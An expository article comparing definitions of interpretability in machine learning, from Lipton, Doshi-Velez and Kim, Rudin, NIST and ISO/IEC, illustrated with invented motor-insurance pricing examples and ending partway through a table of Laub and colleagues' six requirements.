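# What makes a predictive model interpretable: domain requirements, cause and effect, and human understanding

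## Predictive models and the question of what makes one interpretable

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a predictive model arrives at its predictions. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have written about it since at least the early 1990s, and it became pressing once courts, hospitals and lenders began to act on the output of models that nobody could understand. Researchers still have no agreed definition. This matters in practice because a law or a company's rules may require an interpretable model, and two competent people can disagree about whether a given model is interpretable.

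Motor insurance is a convenient setting for examining the dispute because its models often use about a dozen inputs or fewer, most with plain meanings, and many parties care how the models work. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) lists shareholders, regulators, customers and reinsurers among those whose interests depend on the premiums.

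### How a predictive model works

A predictive model is a function, fitted to data, that turns inputs into a prediction. An insurer, for example, might use a driver's age, region and the power of their car to predict how many claims the driver will make in a year. Training uses past data to set the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define models broadly enough to include both Newton's law of gravitation and neural networks. In their view, the two differ only in size, form and practical detail.

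Training needs a measure of error, which statisticians call the loss. A computer searches for the parameter values that make the average loss over the training data as small as possible. For claim counts a common choice is the Poisson deviance. If a driver makes N claims and the model predicted μ, the loss is

2 × [N log(N/μ) − (N − μ)],

where log is the natural logarithm and the first term counts as zero when N is zero. A prediction of 0.10 claims therefore costs 0.20 if the driver makes no claim and about 2.81 if the driver makes one. An insurer that had to give every driver the same prediction would minimize this loss by predicting the average claim rate. Inputs allow the model to do better by separating higher risks from lower ones.

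Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, use this measure to compare models on 676,782 French motor policies. The policyholders made 35,976 claims over roughly 357,000 years of cover, a rate of 10.07% a year. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko set aside 100,000 policies and score every model only on those, because a model can fit its training data well and still predict badly for new drivers.

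This procedure does not favor models that are easy to understand. Whether people can understand the resulting model depends largely on the kind of function the modeler chose at the start.

### Linear, additive and neural models

The generalized linear model is the traditional tool of insurance pricing. It multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results together with a constant. A link function connects this sum to the prediction. With claim counts the link is usually the logarithm:

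log(expected claims per year) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Adding on the log scale is the same as multiplying on the ordinary scale, so each coefficient translates into a percentage change in the claim rate. A well-known weakness of the model is that it cannot represent an interaction between two inputs unless an actuary adds a term for it. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko give the example of an 18-year-old with a powerful car in a dense city, whose risk may differ from what separate terms for age, power and location would suggest. Their reference model for the French data starts with nine pieces of information about each policy, and hand-built terms of this and other kinds bring it to 48 covariates.

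A generalized additive model keeps the sum and drops the straight lines. In place of a coefficient, each input has a shape function, a curve that gives the input's contribution at every value it can take. Modelers often add surfaces for pairs of inputs:

log(expected claims per year) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

An input's main effect is its contribution alone, and an interaction effect is the extra contribution of two or more inputs taken together. A generalized linear model with no interaction terms is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

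A neural network computes its prediction in layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the parameters. Training finds interactions between inputs without an actuary's help. According to Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, the network's strength comes from the new features its layers build out of the inputs, but the complexity of those features makes it hard to see how the inputs jointly produce a prediction.

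In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) proposed a sum of neural networks in which each network receives a single input. Each network's output is a shape function, which a person can plot like any other curve. Much of the disagreement about interpretability is sharpest over models of this type.

### An invented pricing example

The figures in this example are invented. An insurer has an additive model with two inputs, driver age and bonus-malus score. The bonus-malus score is a record of past claims. In the French data it runs from 50 to 230, new drivers enter at 100, and a higher number means a worse record. The model's base rate is 0.10 claims a year, close to the real French average. For one young driver with a poor record the shape functions give these values:

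| Term | Contribution on the log scale | Effect on the claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | log(0.10) ≈ −2.30 | 0.10 claims a year |
| Driver age | +0.20 | × 1.22 |
| Bonus-malus score | +0.35 | × 1.42 |
| Interaction of the two | −0.05 | × 0.95 |
| Prediction | −1.80 | about 0.165 claims a year |

The three contributions add up to 0.50, and exp(0.50) is about 1.65, so the model predicts 1.65 times the base rate.

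A reader can see from this sum that the driver's record raises the prediction by 42%, more than the 22% from the driver's age. The interaction is small and negative, so youth and a bad record together raise the prediction slightly less than the two separate terms imply. Without the interaction, the prediction would be about 0.173. The reader can also work out how a change would affect the prediction. If the age curve and the interaction surface are both zero at age 45, a 45-year-old with the same record would get a prediction of 0.10 × 1.42, or about 0.142. The bonus-malus contribution stays the same because it does not depend on age.

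An actuary can also check the model across drivers by plotting the bonus-malus curve over its whole range and looking for any stretch where a worse record lowers the predicted claims. The check must include the interaction surface, since it can reverse a slope that looks right on the main curve.

An ordinary neural network could give the same driver the same 0.165. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, it has 281 parameters. Each unit in the first layer combines age with the bonus-malus score, and the second layer combines the outputs of the first, so no single parameter is the contribution of age. Someone who read all 281 numbers would still not know which input mattered more for this driver, or whether a worse record always raises the prediction.

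A person can understand a network with two inputs without looking at its weights, by running it on many imaginary drivers and plotting the results as a single surface. This stops working as the number of inputs grows, because nine inputs with ten possible values each make a billion combinations. An additive model with the same nine inputs and every possible pair consists of 9 curves and 36 surfaces, which 3,690 values describe completely. The additive model therefore leaves a person much less to inspect, though 36 surfaces may still be more than most people would care to study.

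The separate contributions also need a convention to be meaningful. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that data can determine only their sum. If the modeler raises the age curve by 0.10 everywhere and lowers the bonus-malus curve by 0.10, every prediction stays the same, but the driver's contributions become 0.30 and 0.25, and age appears to matter more. The usual remedy is to center each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. The 0.20 for age then means 0.20 above the average contribution of age among the insurer's drivers. Centering does not help when two inputs carry nearly the same information. If two inputs were identical, a model could assign the entire effect to either one and predict equally well. Age and bonus-malus score overlap somewhat, because young drivers have had little time to earn a good score.

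### Black boxes and explanations

People call a model a "black box" either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, has a secret formula, but Rudin cites evidence that the formula is not complicated, so publishing it would let people understand the model. A deep neural network is too complicated to comprehend even with published weights, because anyone can see which inputs it uses and run it, but nobody can follow the calculation. Secrecy can also encourage complexity. Rudin notes that outsiders can easily reconstruct a very simple secret model, which gives a vendor a reason to make it complicated.

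Disputes about interpretability mostly concern complexity, and researchers respond to it in two broad ways. They can build an inherently interpretable model, which is designed for people to read directly, or keep the black box and produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model constructed after training. Rudin writes that such an explanation is most often a second model meant to reproduce most of the first model's behavior. For instance, an analyst could fit an additive model to the 281-parameter network's predictions for thousands of drivers and read off the curves. Other post-hoc methods summarize behavior without building a second model. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one input's values among the policies and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

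In the additive example, the sum is both the explanation and the calculation, so the two cannot differ. A post-hoc explanation is usually an approximation and can misdescribe the model.

Many authors use "explainable" for black boxes that come with post-hoc explanations and "interpretable" for models that need none. Gambhir and colleagues instead use interpretability to refer to a model's structure and explainability to refer to its connection to scientific knowledge. In their view, a researcher can pursue either one by design or after the fact.

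### What a definition should do

A definition of interpretability is of little use unless it settles disputed cases. Laub and colleagues give the example of neural networks, which engineers can explain in general terms but widely regard as black boxes. A definition that requires only that people can explain the model might count them as interpretable. The neural additive model is a harder case. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, holds that understanding how a model decides includes understanding the role of each parameter, a condition that Laub and colleagues do not impose. Taken strictly, this condition excludes the neural additive model's curves, however clearly they are plotted, because each comes from hundreds of weights.

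The verdict should also be testable, so that two people who examine the same model can check it and agree. The definition should guide design by telling a modeler what to build before training starts. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions meet neither requirement. In a companion theory paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues describe the gap in terms of training. The instruction "minimize the loss, subject to the model being interpretable for this person" is easy to state, but they write that it is an open question which formal conditions belong in its second half.

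Rudin doubts that any single set of conditions could fill the gap, because what helps people understand a model differs from one field to another. Using few inputs usually makes an insurance or medical model easier to understand, but an image classifier would be no clearer if it used only a few pixels. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore offer something closer to a template, in which an interpretable model obeys constraints chosen for its domain so that people can understand it more easily. Once specialists have written down their constraints, checking a model against them is a fairly definite task, but the template leaves it to the specialists to choose the right ones.

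Laub and colleagues fill in this template for insurance. They define an interpretable pricing model as one that follows domain-specific requirements which make cause and effect within the model transparent and easy for people to understand. The definition has three parts:

- **Domain requirements** are the conditions that specialists set, such as the condition that predicted claims never fall as the bonus-malus score worsens. Gambhir and colleagues would leave this part out, since they treat interpretability as independent of domain knowledge.
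- **Cause and effect** here means how the prediction changes when an input changes, as when the example moved the driver's age to 45. How a driver's real accident risk would change is a different question.
- **Human understanding** is the purpose of the other two parts, and it depends on facts about people as well as on facts about the model.

Laub and colleagues conclude that a model containing neural networks can meet this definition even if nobody knows what each of its parameters does.

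## Competing definitions of interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Researchers' definitions differ on what a person must be able to do with an interpretable model. Some require that a person can describe the model in words, others that they can find the cause of a decision or predict the output, and one that they can learn something about the world.

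### Understandable terms

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present ..." a definition that later authors often quote. They adapted it from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and admit that explanation has no formal definition. Their definition also doesn't specify who the human is, or whether the explanation should cover the training procedure, the whole model or a single prediction.

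Doshi-Velez and Kim hope to settle such questions by experiment. A researcher could give people an input and an explanation, then ask them to predict the model's output or to say which change to the input would produce a different output. The definition then becomes precise only after the researcher picks a task and a group of people.

Gilpin and colleagues (2018) also tie interpretability to human understanding. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes their view that a good explanation leaves people unable to "keep asking why." However, *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) reports psychological research showing that people favor simple explanations over ones that are more likely to be true. A false explanation could therefore end the questions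 sooner than a correct one.

In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) keep Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording but define two of its terms more precisely. Explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or at least give a person what they need to construct them. Understandable terms should come from knowledge of the task's domain. In image recognition, these terms are image patches or visual concepts such as colors and parts of objects, because single pixels mean nothing to people. Most inputs to a motor insurance model, such as driver age, already meet this condition.

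Neither condition limits size, so the survey counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. It also counts very deep decision trees and linear models with a huge number of inputs, as long as the inputs make sense to people. In response to the objection that nobody could run such a model in their head, the survey maintains that the model is still interpretable.

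### Causes and predictions

Biran and Cotton (2017) and Miller (2019) define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Drawing on Miller, Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes a fully interpretable model as one in which a person can understand everything inside it that causes a given output.

This approach excludes some explanations that are given in understandable terms. Silva and colleagues report that Biran and Cotton reserve "interpretability" for a model's internal operations and point out that a system can justify its output without being interpretable. Suppose an insurer's neural network predicts 0.165 claims a year for a driver, and a separate program gives "poor claims record" as the reason. Anyone can understand that reason, and it may be true of the driver, but the driver's record may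 have played no part in the network's calculation.

In Mittelstadt's summary, Kim and colleagues (2016) define a model as interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. A person can do this without understanding causes. For example, a broker who has seen thousands of quotes from one insurer may predict its prices well while knowing nothing about how the insurer computes them. Conversely, an actuary may know which inputs raised a driver's prediction and still need a calculator to get the number.

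Prediction has the advantage that researchers can score it, but they must first decide how close a guess has to be and which drivers to ask about. If most of a model's predictions are near the average and the tolerance is loose, a person can score well by guessing the average every time, without understanding the model.

### Lipton's division of the concept

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

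Simulatability applies to the entire model and, in its strictest sense, means that a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Lipton also describes it as the ability to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model can meet the second description without meeting the first. The 281-parameter network in the invented pricing example needs 250 multiplications per prediction, which a person with a calculator could finish in about an hour without understanding the network any better.

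Decision trees complicate this further because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the computation needed for one prediction. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each prediction can have more than a million endpoints. Anyone can trace one prediction through it in a minute or two, but nobody could understand the whole tree at once. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation for one prediction. Both depend on a subjective judgment of what counts as a reasonable time, though Lipton adds that, because human cognition is limited, these judgments differ by only several orders of magnitude.

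Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might hold all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs don't meet this requirement. Even when a model does, the intuitive explanation can be a poor one. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who read the weight as the effect of the vaccine could get even its direction wrong.

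Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on data not yet collected. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning offered no such guarantee. This guarantee is useful to a company that retrains its model automatically, but it does not help anyone understand the trained model. A linear model with 100,000 inputs, for example, trains predictably but is too large for a person to understand.

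Lipton uses these distinctions to reject the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when modelers heavily engineer the inputs, as they often must to match a deep network's accuracy. The French reference model, with its many hand-built terms, is a mild example. Lipton adds that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

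Post-hoc interpretation includes written explanations, visualizations, comparisons with similar cases, and local explanations of the model's behavior around a single input. Lipton remarks that people are interpretable in this sense, if at all. Nobody can inspect how a brain reaches a decision, and the process that produces someone's stated reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision.

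An explanation can misrepresent how a decision was made. Lipton cites evidence that university admissions staff have attributed decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when these reasons disguised racial or gender discrimination. Machine explanations can mislead in a similar way. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, generates explanations for them. These can sound plausible without describing how the first model chose the moves.

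Biran and Cotton would not call such a system interpretable. Lipton allows both senses of "interpretable" but wants anyone who uses the word to define it. In Lipton's view, a researcher can demonstrate transparency directly, but a claim of post-hoc interpretability needs a stated objective and evidence that the explanations achieve it.

### Knowledge for an audience

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define an activity instead of a property of models. For them, interpretable machine learning is the use of models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data." They judge the results by three standards:

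- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about.

When an insurer trains a neural network and then approximates it with additive curves, the network may learn a false pattern about drivers, or the curves may misdescribe the network. An actuary who wants to learn about drivers needs to avoid both errors. An auditor who wants to know whether the network treats some customers unfairly cares more about the second, because the auditor is examining the network itself. Murdoch and colleagues likewise write that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy in a fairness audit.

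They also require stability. If small changes to the data change a model's coefficients, nobody should interpret those coefficients. The definitions based on understandable terms don't require stability, so a clear explanation could meet them even if the pattern it describes would vanish on retraining.

An interpretation's relevancy depends on its audience. Murdoch and colleagues note that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, though these interpretations should not contradict one another.

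### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes interpretability from explainability in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for organizations that build or use AI. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes." Roughly, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

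In a report for NIST on the psychology behind the distinction between explanation and interpretation, Broniatowski gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Broniatowski argues that people usually base decisions on a simple gist rather than a precise figure. A beachgoer who sees a 6.1342% chance of rain may conclude only that it almost certainly won't rain.

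NIST's definition of interpretability conflicts with how many researchers use the word. The additive pricing model is a standard example of an interpretable model because its mechanism is visible, but NIST treats a visible mechanism as part of explainability. A neural network whose mechanism nobody can follow might still be interpretable under NIST's definition if its output has a clear meaning for the insurer's staff.

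The distinction is also hard to maintain in practice. NIST suggests addressing poor interpretability by telling people why the system made a particular prediction, but an honest answer usually depends on the mechanism. For example, US credit rules, which Broniatowski cites, require a lender that refuses an application to disclose its principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. The applicant needs a meaningful reason, and the lender cannot be sure that reason is accurate without knowing how its model reached the score.

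NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these subjects is related to the two definitions, and the 2023 wording remains in effect until NIST publishes the new version.

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical specification, TS 6254, titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. The specification acknowledges that the field's terms are inconsistent and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term, defining it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour."

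A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification also defines a narrower property, intrinsic interpretability. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its structure or content contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A note adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. This definition is close to what many researchers mean by an inherently interpretable model, but it depends largely on what counts as "intelligible".

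In the same draft, either a rationale or a justification can count as a reason for a system's behavior. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part in producing it. The program that printed "poor claims record" could therefore contribute to explainability in the draft's sense, although Biran and Cotton would deny that it makes the network interpretable. The difference matters to a customer disputing a premium, because correcting a mistake in the claims record will not lower the premium if the network never used the record.

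### Three hard cases

Three cases show how far these definitions disagree. The first is a large neural network whose general operation engineers understand well, down to the arithmetic of each unit, although nobody knows what function it has learned. The second is the Linux source code, which is not a predictive model but is a useful test because programmers can understand any part of it and nobody can hold all of it in mind. The third is a model that predicts the average of 0.1007 claims a year for every French motor policy.

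The table applies each definition as worded. The verdict on Linux comes from the survey itself, and the verdict on the training of neural networks comes from Lipton.

| What the definition requires | Neural network | Linux source code | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation in understandable terms | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Rules in the terms of the domain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding of a decision's causes | No | In part | Yes |
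| Ability to predict outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Simulatability | No | No | Yes |
| Decomposability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic transparency | No | Does not apply | Yes |
| Relevant knowledge about the domain | No | Does not apply | No |
| Account of the mechanism (NIST explainability) | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning of the output (NIST interpretability) | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Reasons clear to a given audience (ISO/IEC) | No | For programmers | Yes |

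Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition leaves it unclear whether the network is interpretable, because engineers can give a general explanation of it. That explanation would be the same for a network that priced every driver sensibly and one that charged careful drivers more. Most people who ask whether a model is interpretable want to know about the function it has learned, and the definition needs an extra clause to say so. Zhang and colleagues supply one in their survey. They treat the general study of neural networks as a separate field and ask for explanations of the trained network's inner workings and its mapping from inputs to outputs.

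Post-hoc methods could change whether the network counts as interpretable under several of these definitions. Extracting accurate rules from it would satisfy the survey's condition, and Murdoch and colleagues would accept the rules as an interpretation if they were also relevant. The network would still fail decomposability, because its parameters would be no easier to understand.

Definitions of interpretability differ in whether they concern understanding a system's parts or the whole. A programmer can trace why one command failed in Linux, but cannot predict what the whole system will do in every situation. Mittelstadt describes a similar division for predictive models. A person can grasp a small model as a whole, while a large one may allow only modular understanding, such as knowing what one weight in a linear model does. Modular understanding is enough to repair a known fault, but someone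 who must guarantee that, for every driver, predicted claims never fall as the bonus-malus score worsens needs to know how the modules act together.

The constant model, which predicts 0.1007 for every driver, meets every definition of interpretability except the one by Murdoch and colleagues. A customer who asks why the figure is 0.1007 can get a complete answer in one sentence. But the model contains no knowledge about how a driver's characteristics relate to claims, which the definition by Murdoch and colleagues requires.

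Accuracy already has its own measures, and a definition of interpretability that includes it makes it harder to ask whether a company gave up accuracy to gain interpretability. It seems better to count the constant model, which makes the same prediction for every input, as interpretable and reject it for predicting badly.

A complex model can also make constant predictions. If the ten weights in the last layer of the 281-parameter network were all zero, it would give every driver the same prediction. Anyone who knew this could predict every output, yet 270 of the parameters would still be numbers with no apparent meaning. Whether this network is interpretable depends on whether the definition concerns what a model does or how its makers built it.

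### Doubts about the whole notion

Some authors doubt that a general definition of interpretability is possible or that the field needs one. Murphy (2023), in the textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, holds that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. The hard cases give this view some support, because the conflicting verdicts on them each suit some purpose, and a single formula would allow only one.

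Still, fairness and privacy were once informal ideas too, and Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that researchers in those areas have made rapid progress by formalizing their criteria. Murphy's claim concerns only a universal definition, so it does not rule out exact conditions for one field, such as motor insurance. Despite this claim, Barbiero and colleagues have proposed a general definition in terms of symmetries.

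Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the notion of interpretability is unclear and that people can often achieve the aims behind it by other means. If that is right, finding a better definition hardly matters.

Many aims fit Krishnan's argument. Lipton notes that if trusting a model only means being confident that it performs well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. An insurer doesn't need to understand a model to measure its accuracy on policies held back from training. It can also check for a known kind of discrimination by comparing predictions across groups, and build a network so that a worse claims record never lowers the prediction.

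Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation, such as those for postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They exempt a system if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and used it enough to trust it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability is needed because of incompleteness, which means that people cannot fully state what they want from the system. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be quantified and reasoned about, as when an engineer does not know exactly where a missile is. A company that wants its model to be fair, however, may be unable to list every kind of unfairness, and then it cannot write a test for each. They give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, whose gender bias was unintended and became apparent only afterward.

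Doshi-Velez and Kim disagree with Krishnan about problems that nobody has anticipated. Separate tests work well for anticipated problems, and interpretability is supposed to help with the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument depends on people noticing unanticipated problems when they look at a readable model, and whether people do so is an empirical question.

Separate tests of a model's average accuracy are also of little use to a customer who wants to challenge a decision. Lipton argues that explanations can support a challenge only if they rest on claims that can be shown to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when those claims prove false. Another procedure, such as having a person review the case afresh, might also let the customer challenge the decision.

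### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that interpretability is relative to an audience and a purpose. This is their reply to the complaint that the notion is unclear. On this view, "the model is interpretable" is incomplete until someone specifies the audience and purpose, much as "the road is passable" is incomplete until someone names the vehicle.

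Several of the definitions already have room for an audience. ISO/IEC refers to "a given human audience," Murdoch and colleagues require relevance to a particular one, and Broniatowski urges designers to ask for whom a system should be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest some of the details that might matter, though they present them as hypotheses for testing:

- whether the person needs to understand the whole model or one decision;
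- how much time the person has;
- what the person already knows;
- which part of the problem nobody has managed to specify, and how serious the gap is.

The additive model with nine inputs has nine curves and 36 surfaces. An actuary with a week to spare could inspect all 45 plots. A call-center employee with a customer on the line could not, but could read out the two largest contributions to that customer's premium. A regulator who wants to know whether a worse claims record ever lowers the prediction needs only the curve for the bonus-malus score and the eight surfaces that involve it. Simply calling the model interpretable or uninterpretable would mislead at least one of these people.

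Treating interpretability as relative to the user and their purpose also resolves some of the disagreement over the hard cases. Linux is interpretable for a developer fixing one component, but not for someone who must vouch for the whole system. A customer can fully understand the constant model, which always makes the same prediction, but an actuary learns nothing about accident risk from it.

A drawback of defining interpretability relative to an audience and a task is that a vendor can pick a convenient audience. Almost any model is interpretable to somebody for some purpose, so a law that requires an "interpretable" model without naming the people and the task rules out very few models. The definition also implies that a model could become interpretable merely because its owner hired a more skilled analyst, which would be odd.

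In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) ties interpretability to the complexity of a model's assumptions, and argues that part of this complexity remains no matter what language people use to state the model or how skilled they are. Scorzato starts from the well-known problem in the philosophy of science that infinitely many models fit any given set of data but make different predictions about new cases. Data alone therefore cannot show that a model is reliable, and people also have to judge its assumptions. Scorzato thinks the assumptions of a deep neural network are so complex that they hinder this judgment.

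This also bears on Krishnan's objection. When an insurer tests a model on held-back policies, the result shows how accurate the model will be for future drivers only if they resemble past drivers in the ways that affect its predictions. Someone has to judge whether they do, which is difficult without knowing what the model relies on.

However, interpretability depends on the audience as well as the model's complexity. An actuary could make sense of an additive model with inputs such as driver age and region, but not of an equally complex one whose inputs are anonymous codes. Complexity limits what anyone can understand, and within that limit, interpretability depends on what particular people know and what they need to do.

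The definition by Laub and colleagues does not specify who must find a pricing model easy to understand. An actuary can read a plotted surface that would confuse most customers, so a model containing neural networks could meet the definition for an insurer's staff but not for its customers.

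## Definitions built on the requirements of a domain

Laub and colleagues say that experts in the field where people will use a pricing model should decide what makes it interpretable, but they do not specify who must understand it. The idea that experts should decide comes from Rudin and colleagues, whose survey's first principle is that an interpretable model obeys constraints particular to its domain, so that people can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data.

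Because of the "or", a model could satisfy this principle if its predictions were easier to understand, even if its calculations stayed obscure. Rudin and colleagues call such a model partially interpretable. For tabular data, where each column has its own meaning, they usually prefer a fully interpretable model, whose entire calculation a person can follow.

### Interpretability as an optimization problem

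Rudin and colleagues also express the principle as a training problem:

minimize over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to: InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

Here f is a candidate model, F is the set of models the search may consider, and z₁ to zₙ are the training examples. The first term is the average loss, and ordinary training minimizes only this term. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the modeler will give up to reduce it. The model must meet the constraint regardless of the effect on accuracy.

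Suppose an insurer is choosing among four additive models, and the penalty is the number of curves and surfaces in each. The losses below are invented. The last three columns give the loss plus the penalty for different values of C.

| Model | Terms | Average loss | C = 0.0001 | C = 0.001 | C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 curves, 36 surfaces | 45 | 0.4450 | 0.4495 | 0.4900 | 0.8950 |
| 6 curves, 4 surfaces | 10 | 0.4460 | **0.4470** | 0.4560 | 0.5460 |
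| 3 curves | 3 | 0.4500 | 0.4503 | **0.4530** | 0.4800 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0.4605 | 0.4605 | 0.4605 | **0.4605** |

When C is zero, the search selects the largest model because it has the lowest loss. As C rises, the search selects smaller and smaller models, until it reaches one that uses no facts about the driver.

A hard constraint, by contrast, rules out any model that breaks it, however good that model's total is. If the insurer requires that predicted claims never fall as the bonus-malus score worsens, and the ten-term model breaks this rule for a few drivers, the search must discard that model. Rudin and colleagues also count the choice of model type as a constraint, so a modeler who decides to use only decision trees has already imposed one.

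The formula does not determine C. Rudin and colleagues suggest either asking users what trade-off they want or choosing C by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. But cross-validation finds the value that predicts best, which may not produce a model that actuaries can read.

Adding constraints does not necessarily reduce accuracy much. For many problems, a large number of different models predict almost equally well, and Rudin and colleagues cite a result that some of the models are more likely to be interpretable in such cases. However, they write that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy to some extent, particularly in extremely small models.

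Each field defines its own penalty and constraint. Rudin and colleagues think trying to list all the possibilities would be as futile as trying to list every measure of predictive accuracy.

### The insurance definition, clause by clause

Laub and colleagues specify what interpretability requires in insurance pricing. Their training problem has several penalties, each with its own weight, and they impose the hard constraints through the choice of F, the family of models that the search considers. They note that penalties can also enforce conditions unrelated to interpretability.

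Laub and colleagues begin their definition by stating that an interpretable pricing model "follows a set of domain-specific requirements." A model that fails any one of them is not interpretable under this definition. They claim the advantage that two people with the same list should reach the same verdict. This works for yes-or-no conditions, such as whether predicted claims ever fall as the bonus-malus score worsens, but less well for sparsity and smoothness, which are matters of degree. Two actuaries using the same list could still disagree about whether a model is sparse or smooth enough to be interpretable. Laub and colleagues leave the number of terms to the modeler's judgment, and a smoothness penalty with a tiny weight would barely smooth the curves.

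The requirements are meant to clarify "the cause and effect within the model." Laub and colleagues take this emphasis from a book by Thampi (2022), who says interpretability includes being able to consistently predict a model's output, understand the reasons for it, see how it changes with the inputs and find the model's errors. For insurance, they ask for an exact description of how each rating factor (an input used to set prices, such as the driver's age) influences the output and how the factors interact.

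The word "exact" excludes most post-hoc explanations, which only approximate the model. Adding such an explanation to a neural network therefore does not make the network interpretable under this definition.

Finally, cause and effect must be "transparent and easily understood by humans." Laub and colleagues give no test for whether something is easily understood, but their discussion suggests that they have actuaries in mind, since they want relationships that actuaries can reasonably explain and justify to stakeholders. On this reading, the actuary studies the model and explains it to everyone else. A model could then be interpretable even if no customer understood its plots, as long as someone at the insurer could answer customers' questions correctly.

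None of these clauses mentions parameters, which is why the definition leaves room for neural networks.

### The six requirements

Laub and colleagues list six "interpretability and practical requirements," some on a model's outputs and others on its form. Requirements on outputs constrain how predictions behave, and anyone who can run the model can look for violations. Requirements on form constrain how the model is put together. The last column of the table applies each requirement, as worded, to an ordinary neural network that combines all its inputs.

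| Requirement | What the model must do | Kind | Could an ordinary neural network meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent main effects | Describe exactly how each input relates to the output | Form | No |
| Transparent interactions | Show which inputs interact and how this changes the prediction | Form | No |
| Ranked variable importance | Measure and rank how much each input matters | Outputs | Yes |
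| Sparsity | Include only inputs with a significant impact | Outputs for inputs, form for terms | In part |
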